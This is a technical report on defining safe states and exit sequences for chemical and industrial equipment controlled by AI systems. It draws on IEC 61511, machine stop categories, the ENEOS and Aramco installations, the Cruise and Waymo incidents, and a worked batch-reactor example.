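# Defining safe states for AI-controlled industrial equipment

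## What a safe state is and where an AI system sits in a plant

In industrial engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a machine or process is safe and can remain so. Engineers define it in advance because every control system eventually fails, for example when a thermometer drifts, a power supply drops out or a program freezes. A bench saw is in a safe state when its blade is still and its motor has no power. Safe states are harder to define for a chemical plant, because switching off the equipment around a vessel full of reacting material does not make the vessel harmless.

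Chemical, gas and refining companies now let AI systems run parts of their plants. This adds a new reason for control to be interrupted, because operators may want to take an AI system out of service when they no longer trust its output, even if no component has broken. The equipment needs a safe state to go to in that case too.

This report uses an invented batch reactor as an example, and all its numbers are illustrative throughout. A batch reactor is a vessel that makes a chemical one charge at a time. This one holds 5,000 kg of a mixture that releases heat as it reacts. The mixture normally sits at 80 °C and must stay below 110 °C, and warming it by one kelvin (one degree Celsius) takes 10 megajoules (MJ) of heat. An AI system sets the cooling and the feed rate, which is how fast raw material flows in.

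### One control loop, and a second loop behind it

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The reactor's main hazard is its own heat. If the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling removes it, the temperature rises, the reaction usually speeds up, and the vessel may burst or vent its contents.

Plants control conditions such as temperature with loops. In the reactor's ordinary temperature loop, a sensor measures 83 °C, a controller compares that with the target of 80 °C, and a valve opens further to let in more cooling water. The loop then repeats. The conventional automation that runs the process this way is called the basic control system. In a large plant, it is usually a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with screens for the operators.

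A second loop backs up the ordinary one, and its only job is to prevent overheating. It has its own thermometer, logic and valves, and no settings for product quality or steam consumption. When the temperature passes a fixed trip point below 110 °C, it shuts off the feed and opens the cooling fully. This automatic action is a safety function, which means it detects a specific hazard and brings about or maintains a safe state. The separate sensors, logic and valves or switches that carry out safety functions make up the safety instrumented system.

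Each safety function protects against a specific hazardous event. A function against overheating gives no protection against overfilling, so each event needs its own response. Engineers record what each safety function must do in a safety requirements specification. The safety function also needs to be separate from the ordinary control loop. If both shared one thermometer and it stuck at 80 °C, the ordinary loop would no longer cool properly and the safety function would never trip.

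Most of this vocabulary comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. *Functional safety* (2009), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, republishes the 2003 edition without technical changes. It defines a basic control system as one that performs no safety function with a claimed safety integrity level, a rating from one to four of how dependably a safety function has to work. The plant's engineers therefore take no rated credit for a basic control system when they argue that the plant is safe, however well it performs. An AI system that controls equipment normally belongs in this unrated category, inside the basic control system or on top of it.

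### The definition in IEC 61511

IEC 61511 defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so a process in its safe state may still carry some risk. In the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), a safety instrumented system's purpose is still to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process.

On its own, the definition is nearly circular. The useful part is the note below it, which the Bureau of Indian Standards also reprinted. The note contains two qualifications.

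Some processes are safe only while something continuously controls them, whether for a short time or indefinitely. If a reactor still contains unreacted raw material, cutting all power would stop the cooling along with the feed, and the temperature would rise. Its safe state therefore requires the feed to be shut and the cooling to keep running, which gives the equipment that maintains the cooling a safety role. According to a note in the standard, systems that keep a process safe through continuous control are rare in the process industries, and engineers have to treat each one as a special case. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the action that maintains the safe state simple. For example, a cooling valve that locks fully open needs much less justification than a controller that keeps adjusting the valve.

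A process may also have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. In the reactor, the feed closes first, then full cooling continues until the leftover raw material has reacted and the mixture is cold. Only then can the cooling stop and the operators empty the vessel. The ordered actions that take equipment from its current state to its safe state form its exit sequence. The order matters because stopping the cooling before the reaction has finished would recreate the original hazard.

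### Terms that sound similar

*Fail-safe design* describes how a component behaves when it breaks or loses power. A feed valve with a spring that closes it when the air supply fails is fail-safe. A safe state describes the whole process, and fail-safe components don't guarantee it. In a power cut, every valve on the reactor may spring to its proper position, but the mixture will still heat up if the cooling-water pump has stopped.

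*Fallback to conventional control* means that a person or another system takes over control. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies ask for "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" control in their voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This is sensible, but in the older vocabulary it is a fallback, because it changes the controller without changing the state of the process.

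A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, shows the difference. ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, uses an AI system there to run a distillation column, a tower that purifies the raw material butadiene. Asked whether this worried them, staff said that the plant has safety instrumentation and that they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story by Yokogawa, the system's supplier. Of these two protections, only the safety instrumentation is there to bring about a safe state. Before the AI system arrived, operators adjusted two valves on the column by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional automation had not solved the problem, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with Yokogawa's support. Going back to normal operation presumably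 means that a person has to start doing this again. A column may well tolerate the change. But if the reactor's mixture is already at 108 °C and climbing, a fallback controller has to deal with the hazard as well as operate the valves.

A *known good* version is different again, since it concerns software. CISA advises plants to maintain a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. Similarly, ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that they could return to the current AI model if a new one failed to work. Restoring an earlier model changes the software but does not itself change physical conditions in the plant, such as the temperature of a vessel's contents.

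### Advice, setpoints and direct actuation

How much a plant depends on an AI system varies with what happens to the system's output. There are roughly three degrees.

When an AI system gives *advice*, its output goes to a screen and a person decides what to do. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, released in April 2026, uses language models to warn control-room operators of trouble ahead. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reported that during pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded. If the assistant stops working, the operators lose this early warning, but all the plant's control loops keep running.

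With *setpoints*, the AI system sends target values to the conventional control system, which moves the valves to meet them. No person approves each change, so this is already closed-loop control. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) described such a system for a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Its developers use a simulator to train a controller on hundreds of thousands of scenarios by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. The controller then sends targets for quantities such as feed intake and reactor outlet temperature directly to the control system. Agents of this type issue new setpoints every few minutes, according to PTQ (2026). The supplier Imubit likewise describes a controller that writes to a plant's existing control system, with operators able to take over at any time.

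With *direct actuation*, the AI system directly sets how far the valve opens. The ENEOS column is the best-documented case. The AI system first ran it for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022, and ENEOS formally adopted the system the next year (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager told Control Global that there had been no model-related problems. The company kept its alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks and shutdowns) active and put rule-based limits around the AI system, which the manager said was "never the only safety barrier". A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acid gas. Yokogawa (2025) connected the agents to its existing control system to use the plant's existing safety functions.

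The difference between setpoints and direct actuation matters for safe states because it determines what happens when the AI system stops. If an AI system that sends the reactor a temperature target suddenly stops, the conventional loop keeps working towards the last target. If the AI system was choosing the valve opening itself, the loop has no controller until something else takes over.

The same installation can also move from advisory mode to closed-loop control. ENEOS had operators review the AI system's recommendations and enter them by hand for about six months before it closed the loop, and an AI platform described in PTQ (2026) also starts in advisory mode. A safe state that was adequate in advisory mode therefore needs to be reassessed when the loop closes.

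The accounts above show that direct AI control of a chemical process exists and can run for years. They provide little evidence of how often it goes wrong, because almost all of them come from suppliers and their customers, who have little reason to publicise failures. In a survey on AI in manufacturing by the consultancy Deloitte, 18 percent of participants reported using "Physical AI / closed-loop systems", compared with 42 percent for machine learning generally. The first category is broad enough to include robots, so the share of plants in which an AI system moves process valves could be far smaller. CISA and its partners recommend limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

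### AI inside the safety function, or outside it

The degrees of control concern AI systems in the ordinary running of a plant. AI can also turn up on the safety side. The technical report TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, for example an image-recognition model that stops a press when a hand comes near;
- conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe;
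- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions.

The main subject here is how conventional safety functions protect AI-controlled equipment. ENEOS and Aramco chose this arrangement, although the stated focus of TR 5469 is the use of AI within safety functions and in their design.

There are good reasons to keep the safety functions conventional. ISO/IEC acknowledge that it is difficult to explain why a machine learning function behaves as it does or to guarantee its performance, and some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, found a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend, which developers would have to bridge with alternative safety arguments. More detailed rules were still being drafted in spring 2026.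 The comment period on one draft part, which contains examples of application (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, TS 22440-3), closed on 11 April.

An AI system can still affect safety in a plant that has conventional safety functions. Engineers design most of these functions to act rarely, when the process or the basic control system has failed. Under the 2003 text of IEC 61511, engineers should normally assess a function that must act more than about once a year by the criteria for continuous operation. An AI system that drives the reactor to its trip point every few months would therefore undermine the original assessment, even if the trip worked each time. Relying on a plant's existing safety functions is sound only if they also catch the new mistakes that an AI controller can make. ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that the AI system operates two valves at once, which a person cannot, and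 sometimes moves them in ways no human would think of.

### Switching off the software

Suppose the operators of the reactor lose confidence in the AI system and stop the program while the mixture is at 80 °C. It shuts down within a second, but the raw material in the vessel keeps reacting. Heating the mixture from 80 °C to its limit of 110 °C takes 30 °C × 10 MJ/°C = 300 MJ, so the mixture reaches its limit once the reaction has released 300 MJ more than the cooling has removed.

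Whether the reactor reaches a safe state when the AI system's signal is lost depends on what the feed and cooling valves do. If they stay where the AI system last put them, raw material keeps flowing in at the same rate, but nothing adjusts the cooling to match. If both valves close, the feed stops, but so does the cooling. The reactor needs the feed valve closed and the cooling valve open, which will happen only if someone has already built that combination into the valves, the safety functions or a fallback controller.

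A watchdog, the usual device for catching frozen software, is an external timer that a program must keep resetting. When the resets stop, the watchdog can cut the power to a group of outputs. This puts the process into a safe state only if the unpowered positions suit what the process is doing at that moment. The watchdog also will not trigger if an AI system resets the timer on time while sending bad commands.

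Staff later told Yokogawa that during the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators unsettled by the AI system's valve movements phoned a colleague several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the system. The answer depends on what the column is doing at the time and where its valves will go next.

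## Why different operating conditions need different safe states

Whether operators can safely stop an AI system depends on the equipment's operating condition, which combines its mode and phase, the status of the equipment, utilities (shared supplies such as electricity, cooling water and compressed air) and controls, and the people present. The same stop command can make a machine safe in one condition and dangerous in another, because cutting the power does not remove the energy already in the machine.

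### Three ways to stop a machine

Safety controls in factories respond to a fault "in almost all situations by switching off the energy", according to ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German association of electrical manufacturers. A power cut also switches off the energy, so the machine reaches its safe state even if its controller and electricity supply fail together.

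Machines can still stop in different ways. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself. This suits a conveyor belt carrying boxes, which friction stops almost at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under control and cuts the power once it is still. This suits an industrial centrifuge, whose heavy drum could otherwise spin for minutes.
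- Category 2 also brakes the machine under control, but leaves the power on. This suits a robot arm that pauses between two welds and has to hold its position.

A category 2 stop gives the least protection, because a motor with power can move again if it receives a bad command. If an AI system steering the robot arm crashed and restarted, the arm could start moving with someone beside it. Designers therefore usually add a separate monitor that cuts the power if the arm leaves its position. Under IEC 60204-1, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. ZVEI also says that after a dangerous failure, a machine must not restart automatically until someone has repaired the fault.

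### Carrying on for a limited time

A machine does not always have to stop as soon as one of its safety functions develops a fault. ZVEI proposes "degraded operation", in which the machine keeps running for a while, for example to finish the current machining step.

The proposal covers machines whose safety functions have two channels, each able to stop the machine on its own. If one channel fails, the other still works, and the risk rises only slowly. ZVEI considers it acceptable to keep running in this condition for up to a week with current systems. When the time runs out or a second fault appears, the machine has to go to its safe state immediately, and the operators cannot start another week without a repair. A machine may run without a time limit if other measures make up for the lost protection, such as extra barriers and trained staff, or a further safety function that restricts dangerous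 movements to creep speed.

The week of continued operation in ZVEI's proposal allows for random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, but not for systematic failures, which come from the design and can affect both channels at once. An AI system that has learned the wrong response has a systematic fault, so the week is no guide to how long a suspect AI system may keep running. ZVEI also requires the component that chooses between continuing and stopping to be at least as dependable as the safety function, which would rule out using an unrated AI system to make that choice. No standard described this kind of operation when ZVEI published its proposal.

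### Energy that remains after the power goes off

How far a moving machine travels after a stop command depends on its surroundings as well as its brakes. ZVEI gives the example of a driverless transport vehicle that brakes when it detects a person. If a pipe bursts and wets the floor, the vehicle may need more distance to stop than its detector covers.

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second detects a person 1 metre ahead, at the limit of its detector's range. On a dry floor, where braking slows it by 4 metres per second every second, it stops in 0.5 metres. On a wet floor, where braking slows it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres and hits the person. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 1 metre per second the vehicle would stop within 0.5 metres on the wet floor. Standstill is the safe state in both conditions, but on a wet floor the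 vehicle can reach it in time only if it is already moving slowly.

If a crane dropped a 2-tonne steel coil from 5 metres, the coil would hit the floor with about 100 kilojoules of energy, roughly that of a family car at 40 km/h. The crane's safe state is therefore to hold the load. Many cranes have a brake that a spring closes and electricity keeps open, so a power cut locks the load in place. A lifting magnet drops its load when the current stops, so it needs a battery. ZVEI says that designers must not rely on removing power where the loss of energy creates a hazard, such as when a clamp loses force and releases a tool.

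Springs, compressed air and hydraulic pressure can move parts of a machine long after the electricity is off. Releasing the pressure is often part of the safe state, but not if that pressure is holding a clamp shut.

Residual heat makes cooling part of the safe state. The lining of a melting furnace stays hot for hours after the power goes off, so water has to keep flowing through the furnace's cooled parts. The material in a chemical reactor stores heat and also keeps producing it.

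Material that sets may need to keep moving. Concrete that hardens in a stopped mixer mainly ruins the mixer. Stopping the stirrer is more dangerous in a reactor that makes a polymer (a plastic or rubber), because the mixture can thicken around the stirrer. Heat from the middle of the vessel then no longer reaches the cooled wall, so the middle keeps getting hotter even though the cooling is running.

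### The same command on two batches

The example reactor shows how much the operating condition matters. Its mixture needs 10 MJ to warm by one degree. Raw material flows in gradually and takes time to react, so the vessel always contains some that has not reacted yet. The batch's unreacted heat is the heat this material will still release.

Closing the feed valve does not remove this heat. In the worst case the cooling has failed too, and all of it stays in the mixture:

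peak temperature = current temperature + (unreacted heat ÷ heat capacity)

With 200 MJ of unreacted heat, a batch at 80 °C warms by 200 ÷ 10 = 20 degrees and peaks at 100 °C. With 450 MJ, it warms by 45 degrees and would reach 125 °C.

| Temperature when the feed closes | Unreacted heat | Peak without cooling | Below the 110 °C limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 200 MJ | 100 °C | Yes |
| 80 °C | 450 MJ | 125 °C | No |
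| 95 °C | 200 MJ | 115 °C | No |

For the 200 MJ batch at 80 °C, closing the feed is enough. For the 450 MJ batch, the cooling must also remove more than 150 MJ, fast enough to keep the mixture below 110 °C throughout. The safe state for this batch is therefore a closed feed valve, an open cooling valve and a running stirrer. If the plant cannot guarantee the cooling, it needs another way to stop the temperature rise, such as cold liquid that operators can run into the vessel.

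Operators cannot distinguish these two batches by temperature alone, because both are at 80 °C. They have to estimate the heat the unreacted material could still release by comparing how much raw material has gone in with how much heat has come out. An AI system that controls both feed and cooling can turn one batch into the other by raising the feed rate and the cooling together, which keeps the mixture at 80 °C while unreacted material builds up.

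The condition also changes during the shutdown. Suppose the 450 MJ batch reacts with the feed closed and the cooling on until the mixture is back at 80 °C with 200 MJ left. From then on it would survive a cooling failure. The calculation is cautious in assuming that no heat escapes, but it leaves out boiling and any further reactions that start at higher temperatures, which could make the outcome worse in a real batch. It also doesn't give the rate of temperature rise, which determines the process safety time, the time between a failure and the hazardous event if nobody acts.

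### Evidence from driverless cars

Failures of AI control are easier to study in driverless cars than in plants, because the cars' operators have to report to regulators. Roads are less predictable than a fenced plant, so we can't infer much from the cases below about how often industrial equipment would fail in the same way. But the same failure mechanisms could occur in a plant.

A driverless car's nearest equivalent to a safe state is its "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, in which the risk need not be minimal.

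On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). According to Koopman, it could have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres) if it had not detected a slipping wheel. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again.

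After many collisions, Cruise's software would pull the car over out of traffic, and after others it would keep the car where it was, depending on the kind of collision and how severe it seemed. In this case the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) and the version filed on the regulator's form, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, but it is dangerous when a person is under the wheels.

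The Cruise car's software already included the right response, but the car failed to use it because it misjudged its condition. Koopman reports that an external technical analysis found no hardware or software failure. A monitor that looked only for broken components would therefore have detected nothing. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled 950 units of the software and updated them so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

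Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified. He suspects that Cruise was in a hurry to clear the road because the public had criticised its cars for stopping and blocking traffic. A later power cut in the same city showed that this criticism had a basis.

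On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up.

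In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, although ordinary traffic caused some of these. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

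The stopped cars affected other people's safety. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others got in the way of fire crews, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautioned that its records were incomplete and that the effects of the stopped cars were hard to separate from those of the power cut.

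Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable safe state for one car at a dark junction, but it stopped being one when hundreds of cars relied on the same remote staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis also blocked one another, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo has since, in effect, made a blackout a separate operating condition by adding a way to mark an area as having one, so that its cars there ask for confirmation less often.

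A plant could run into the same problem if one AI system controls ten reactors that share a cooling-water supply. An operator who takes one reactor off AI control can open its cooling valve fully. If operators take all ten off at once, there may not be enough water to cool every reactor fully, or enough people to watch them all. Engineers therefore have to check that each reactor's safe state still works when the others are shutting down at the same time.

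Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose recording the difference between a vehicle's planned fallback and the one it can achieve in current conditions. They grade fallbacks from T0, the best, to T3, the worst, and subtract the planned grade from the achievable one. If a car should be able to reach the roadside (T1) but parked vehicles force it to stop in its lane (T2), the difference is one grade. The designers then have to qualify their claim, test further or keep the car out of such conditions. The paper gives no trial results for the proposal, but the idea is easy to apply to the reactor. "Feed closed, cooling fully open" is a good planned safe state for the 450 MJ batch, but the reactor can't reach it while the cooling-water pump is out for repair.

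### Would a single emergency stop be safer?

An engineer could reasonably object that several safe states make a system more complicated, and that complicated systems fail more often. An emergency stop that always cuts the power needs no judgement about the operating condition, and staff can test it in a minute. The Cruise crash supports this objection, because the car had two possible responses and selected the wrong one.

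In *Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe a research project in which a robot shared its workspace with people and stopped moving when something unexpected happened. They report that the rules for stopping were so restrictive that the hazards could not harm the operator, even in conditions that nobody had analysed beforehand. But the most dangerous situations they observed arose during and after these emergency states, most of which followed harmless interactions. For example, the robot could stop while holding a load over an area where someone might be. This was a single demonstration project, and the published guidance gives no figures for how often such situations arose.

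ZVEI warns that frequent stops also tempt staff to tamper with protective equipment. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says the rule of always removing power is outdated because a hard stop can itself create hazards. Pilz sells the more elaborate alternatives, and two of its staff helped write ZVEI's paper, so the two sources are not independent. Even so, Pilz agrees that removing power is the right choice wherever a stop is the safe state.

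A single emergency stop works for many machines. The hazard must be motion that ends quickly without power, and nothing can then fall, come loose, heat up or trap anyone. Most conveyors and packaging machines meet these conditions, as does a bench saw with a blade brake. Extra safe states would give these machines more ways to fail and little added protection. A single stop is unsuitable for lifting magnets, power-held clamps, melting furnaces and any reactor that depends on powered cooling.

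Engineers can tell which group a machine belongs to by asking what would happen if the power failed in each operating condition and stayed off for a day. They need the answer even if they never fit an emergency stop, because the power will fail at some point.

Engineers can also change the process so that one response is enough. If they limited the heat that unreacted material in the reactor could release to 250 MJ, the 450 MJ batch could no longer occur. If they also kept the mixture below 85 °C, closing the feed would keep it below 85 + 25 = 110 °C even without cooling. The heat limit has to be enforceable without the AI system, for example through an interlock on the feed valve. It also reduces production, because the reactor has to take in raw material more slowly.

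## How the operating conditions are listed

Engineers can work out an exit sequence only for a condition that someone has written down. They usually begin with the modes named in the plant's documents and add the ones that such documents tend to leave out. Then they combine each mode with the state of the utilities, the people present and the state of the AI system. Finally, they delete the combinations that cannot occur and group the rest by exit sequence.

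### Modes that already have names

Design drawings show which equipment depends on which utility, and operating procedures cover the plant's conditions in order. Neither is fully reliable, because operators' habits drift from the written text. In one refinery procedure, operators typically carried out step 3 before step 2 (Bridges and Marshall, 2016, *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*). *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, recommends including two operators in the review, preferably from different shifts, who can describe how people really do the work.

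Many plants also have a state model, a fixed set of named states in the control software with rules for moving between them. Batch plants usually follow ISA-88, a standard from the automation engineers' society ISA. ISA's *Batch Control* (1995) covers modes, states and the handling of exceptions. *Understanding S88 States*, from the engineering firm E Tech Group, lists the typical states. A batch starts in "idle" and ends in "complete", "stopped" or "aborted". In between, it can run, wait in "held" or "paused", or pass briefly through states such as "starting" and "holding". In the example reactor, "held" could mean that the feed is shut and the mixture stays at 80 °C while operators wait for a laboratory result.

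Packaging machines have a related model called PackML, with up to 17 states. The states available depend on the machine's mode. For example, a machine can be "suspended" during production but not during maintenance, according to the OPC Foundation, which publishes a data standard based on PackML.

No one can tell from a PackML state name whether it is safe to reach into the machine. A "stopped" machine stands still but has power. A "suspended" machine is waiting for other equipment on the line, may keep moving without making anything, and typically resumes without an operator. Someone clearing a jam could be hurt when the next machine on the line becomes free. An "aborted" machine stays in that state until someone corrects the fault and sends a command to clear it. Engineers can copy the state names into their list, but they still have to work out the safe state for each one.

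Continuous plants, which run for months without a break, often have no state model to copy. According to Control Global's *Next Steps*, most continuous control systems were not designed around states, so operators do not automatically know how to reach a safe state when something abnormal happens. This matters for AI control because the distillation column, catalytic cracker and gas plant described earlier all run continuously, and their engineers may have to write the states down for the first time.

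### Start-ups, shutdowns and equipment at rest

Documents cover rare operating modes worst. *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) distinguishes ten kinds of start-up and shutdown across normal, abnormal and emergency operation. An emergency shutdown can end in "a different, safe state" from a normal one, according to *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* from CCPS, an industry-sponsored safety centre. In the reactor, a planned shutdown ends with an empty vessel. An emergency stop may leave the vessel half full of unreacted material with the stirrer off, so the list needs a separate entry for restarting from that state.

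Equipment at rest also belongs on the list, with "shut down but not empty" as a separate condition from "shut down". In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Mississippi had been out of use for five weeks, and staff thought it was isolated. It still held 1,200 gallons (4,500 litres) of a chemical used to make dyes, and steam leaking through closed valves kept heating it. The chemical decomposed and the column exploded, injuring three workers.

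Cleaning is also easy to overlook. At Formosa Plastics in Illinois in 2004, an operator who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to another by mistake, bypassed its interlock and opened it in the middle of a batch. The escaping vapour exploded, killing five people. Clarke (2022) reports in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* that neither of the plant's two hazard reviews had covered the cleaning process.

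The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, reports in its *Safety Digest* that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The CSB also reports that 50 percent of refinery incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

Both figures are old and second-hand. The first comes from a 1995 CCPS book, which cites a 1992 list of large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The 2010 study that CSB cites for the second is the Chemical Processing article by the two ExxonMobil engineers, which is about a review method and itself cites an analysis of past incidents published in 1998. The article adds that a typical plant spends less than 10 percent of its time in such operations. If so, incidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour during these operations as during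 normal running.

Other counts point in the same direction but differ widely in size:

- Bridges and Marshall report that 69 percent of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happened during non-routine operation, which in their count includes maintenance on running equipment. Bridges works for a consultancy in this field.
- Clarke, an engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, cites a 2016 analysis of large losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Failures in operations were the main cause of 57 percent, and 63 percent of these happened during transitions such as start-up. That makes about 36 percent of all the losses.

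Clarke's own review covers only losses above 50 million US dollars, so he warns that it may leave out accidents that hurt many people but cost little. None of these sources separates plants with AI control from the rest. The figures are good evidence that start-ups and shutdowns deserve their own entries, but engineers should not use "five times" as a factor in a risk calculation.

The reasons behind the figures probably apply to AI systems too. Operators get little practice at start-ups because modern plants run for long periods between them. An AI system that learns from a plant's past data has the same problem, since the data include few start-ups. Safety functions may also need different settings during start-up. Morgan's *Automating procedures in the continuous process* describes a plant with a strongly heat-releasing reaction that needed a higher trip temperature during start-up than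 in production, plus a limit on how fast the temperature could change, so the plant's safety instrumented system had to switch between trips according to the phase.

### From 144 combinations to 12 exit sequences

The example reactor has eight phases. The vessel is *empty* at first. During *filling*, a liquid that is harmless by itself goes in, and during *heating*, steam brings it to 80 °C. During *feeding*, the raw material flows in and reacts. During *finishing*, the feed is shut and the leftover raw material reacts. *Emptying* and *cleaning* follow, and cleaning includes maintenance. The eighth phase is *restart* after an emergency stop, with unreacted material still in the vessel.

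Three other things can vary:

- The cooling is full, reduced or absent.
- The room around the reactor is empty, or someone is in it.
- The AI system is working, silent (sending nothing) or wrong (sending commands that do not suit the process).

This gives 8 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 144 combinations.

Some combinations cannot occur. While the vessel is empty or being cleaned, a locked switch disconnects the AI system from the valves, so its only possible state is silent. That removes two of the three AI states in two phases, or 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The key to the room stays trapped in the feed valve until the valve is locked shut, so nobody can enter during feeding. That removes another 3 × 3 = 9 combinations and leaves 111.

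Engineers should delete a combination of conditions from the list only when something physical prevents it. A rule that nobody may enter during feeding would not be enough, because people break rules. Even a physical barrier counts only if staff cannot easily get round it. Formosa's interlock would have kept the valve shut, but the plant had air hoses made for overriding it.

The 111 combinations need far fewer than 111 exit sequences. In this example, every sequence begins by disconnecting the AI system, so the remaining steps are usually the same whether the system was working, silent or wrong. Every sequence also sounds an evacuation alarm, which does no harm in an empty room, so the presence of people changes the sequence only during cleaning.

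| Phase | Cooling | Combinations | Exit sequence after disconnecting the AI system and sounding the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Any | 6 | Keep the valves shut and the stirrer off |
| Filling | Any | 18 | Shut the filling valve |
| Heating | Any | 18 | Shut off the steam |
| Feeding or finishing | Full | 9 | Shut the feed, open the cooling fully, keep stirring |
| Feeding or finishing | Reduced | 9 | As with full cooling, and divert water from less urgent users |
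| Feeding or finishing | None | 9 | Shut the feed, run in cold liquid, keep stirring |
| Emptying | Any | 18 | Shut the outlet valve |
| Cleaning, room empty | Any | 3 | Shut off the washing water, keep the stirrer off |
| Cleaning, someone present | Any | 3 | As with the room empty, and keep fresh air flowing until the person is out |
| Restart | Full | 6 | Stop the stirrer, open the cooling fully |
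| Restart | Reduced | 6 | As with full cooling, and divert water from less urgent users |
| Restart | None | 6 | Stop the stirrer, drain the vessel into a tank of cold liquid |

Full and reduced cooling are listed as separate conditions. Every sequence includes the alarm, but diverting water in every sequence would take cooling away from other reactors when this one did not need it.

Restart and feeding need different exit sequences because of the stirrer. During feeding, the stirrer has to keep running for the cooling to work. After an emergency stop, unreacted material may have settled into a layer while the stirrer was off. Mixing it in all at once could release heat suddenly, so operators restart the stirrer in short bursts, and the exit sequence for restart stops it.

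Going through the combinations one by one is tedious, but it exposes gaps in the design. For example, if the AI system were wrong during heating and opened the feed early, raw material would collect in a mixture still too cool to react, and shutting off the steam would no longer be enough. The engineers would therefore add an interlock that keeps the feed valve shut in every phase except feeding. The table assumes that this interlock exists.

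A single row can also cover batches that differ. The two batches in the previous section, with 200 MJ and 450 MJ of unreacted heat, both belong under "feeding". Engineers can either design the exit sequence for the 450 MJ batch or split the row in two.

### Finding conditions with a guideword review

The variables in the reactor example came from common sense. For a real plant, engineers use more systematic methods, and the most common in the process industries is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team takes each section of the plant and combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For the reactor's cooling water, "no flow" and "less flow" give the absent and reduced states in the table. For each deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

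This form of HAZOP suits steady operation. A different form examines a procedure step by step, and it is the older of the two. The chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, according to Bridges and Marshall. They give a set of seven or eight guidewords for it, which can be tried on one step of the reactor's exit sequence, "shut the feed valve":

- *Missing*: the procedure leaves out a step that should come first, such as disconnecting the AI system.
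- *Skip*: the valve stays open.
- *Part of*: the main valve shuts, but a bypass around it stays open.
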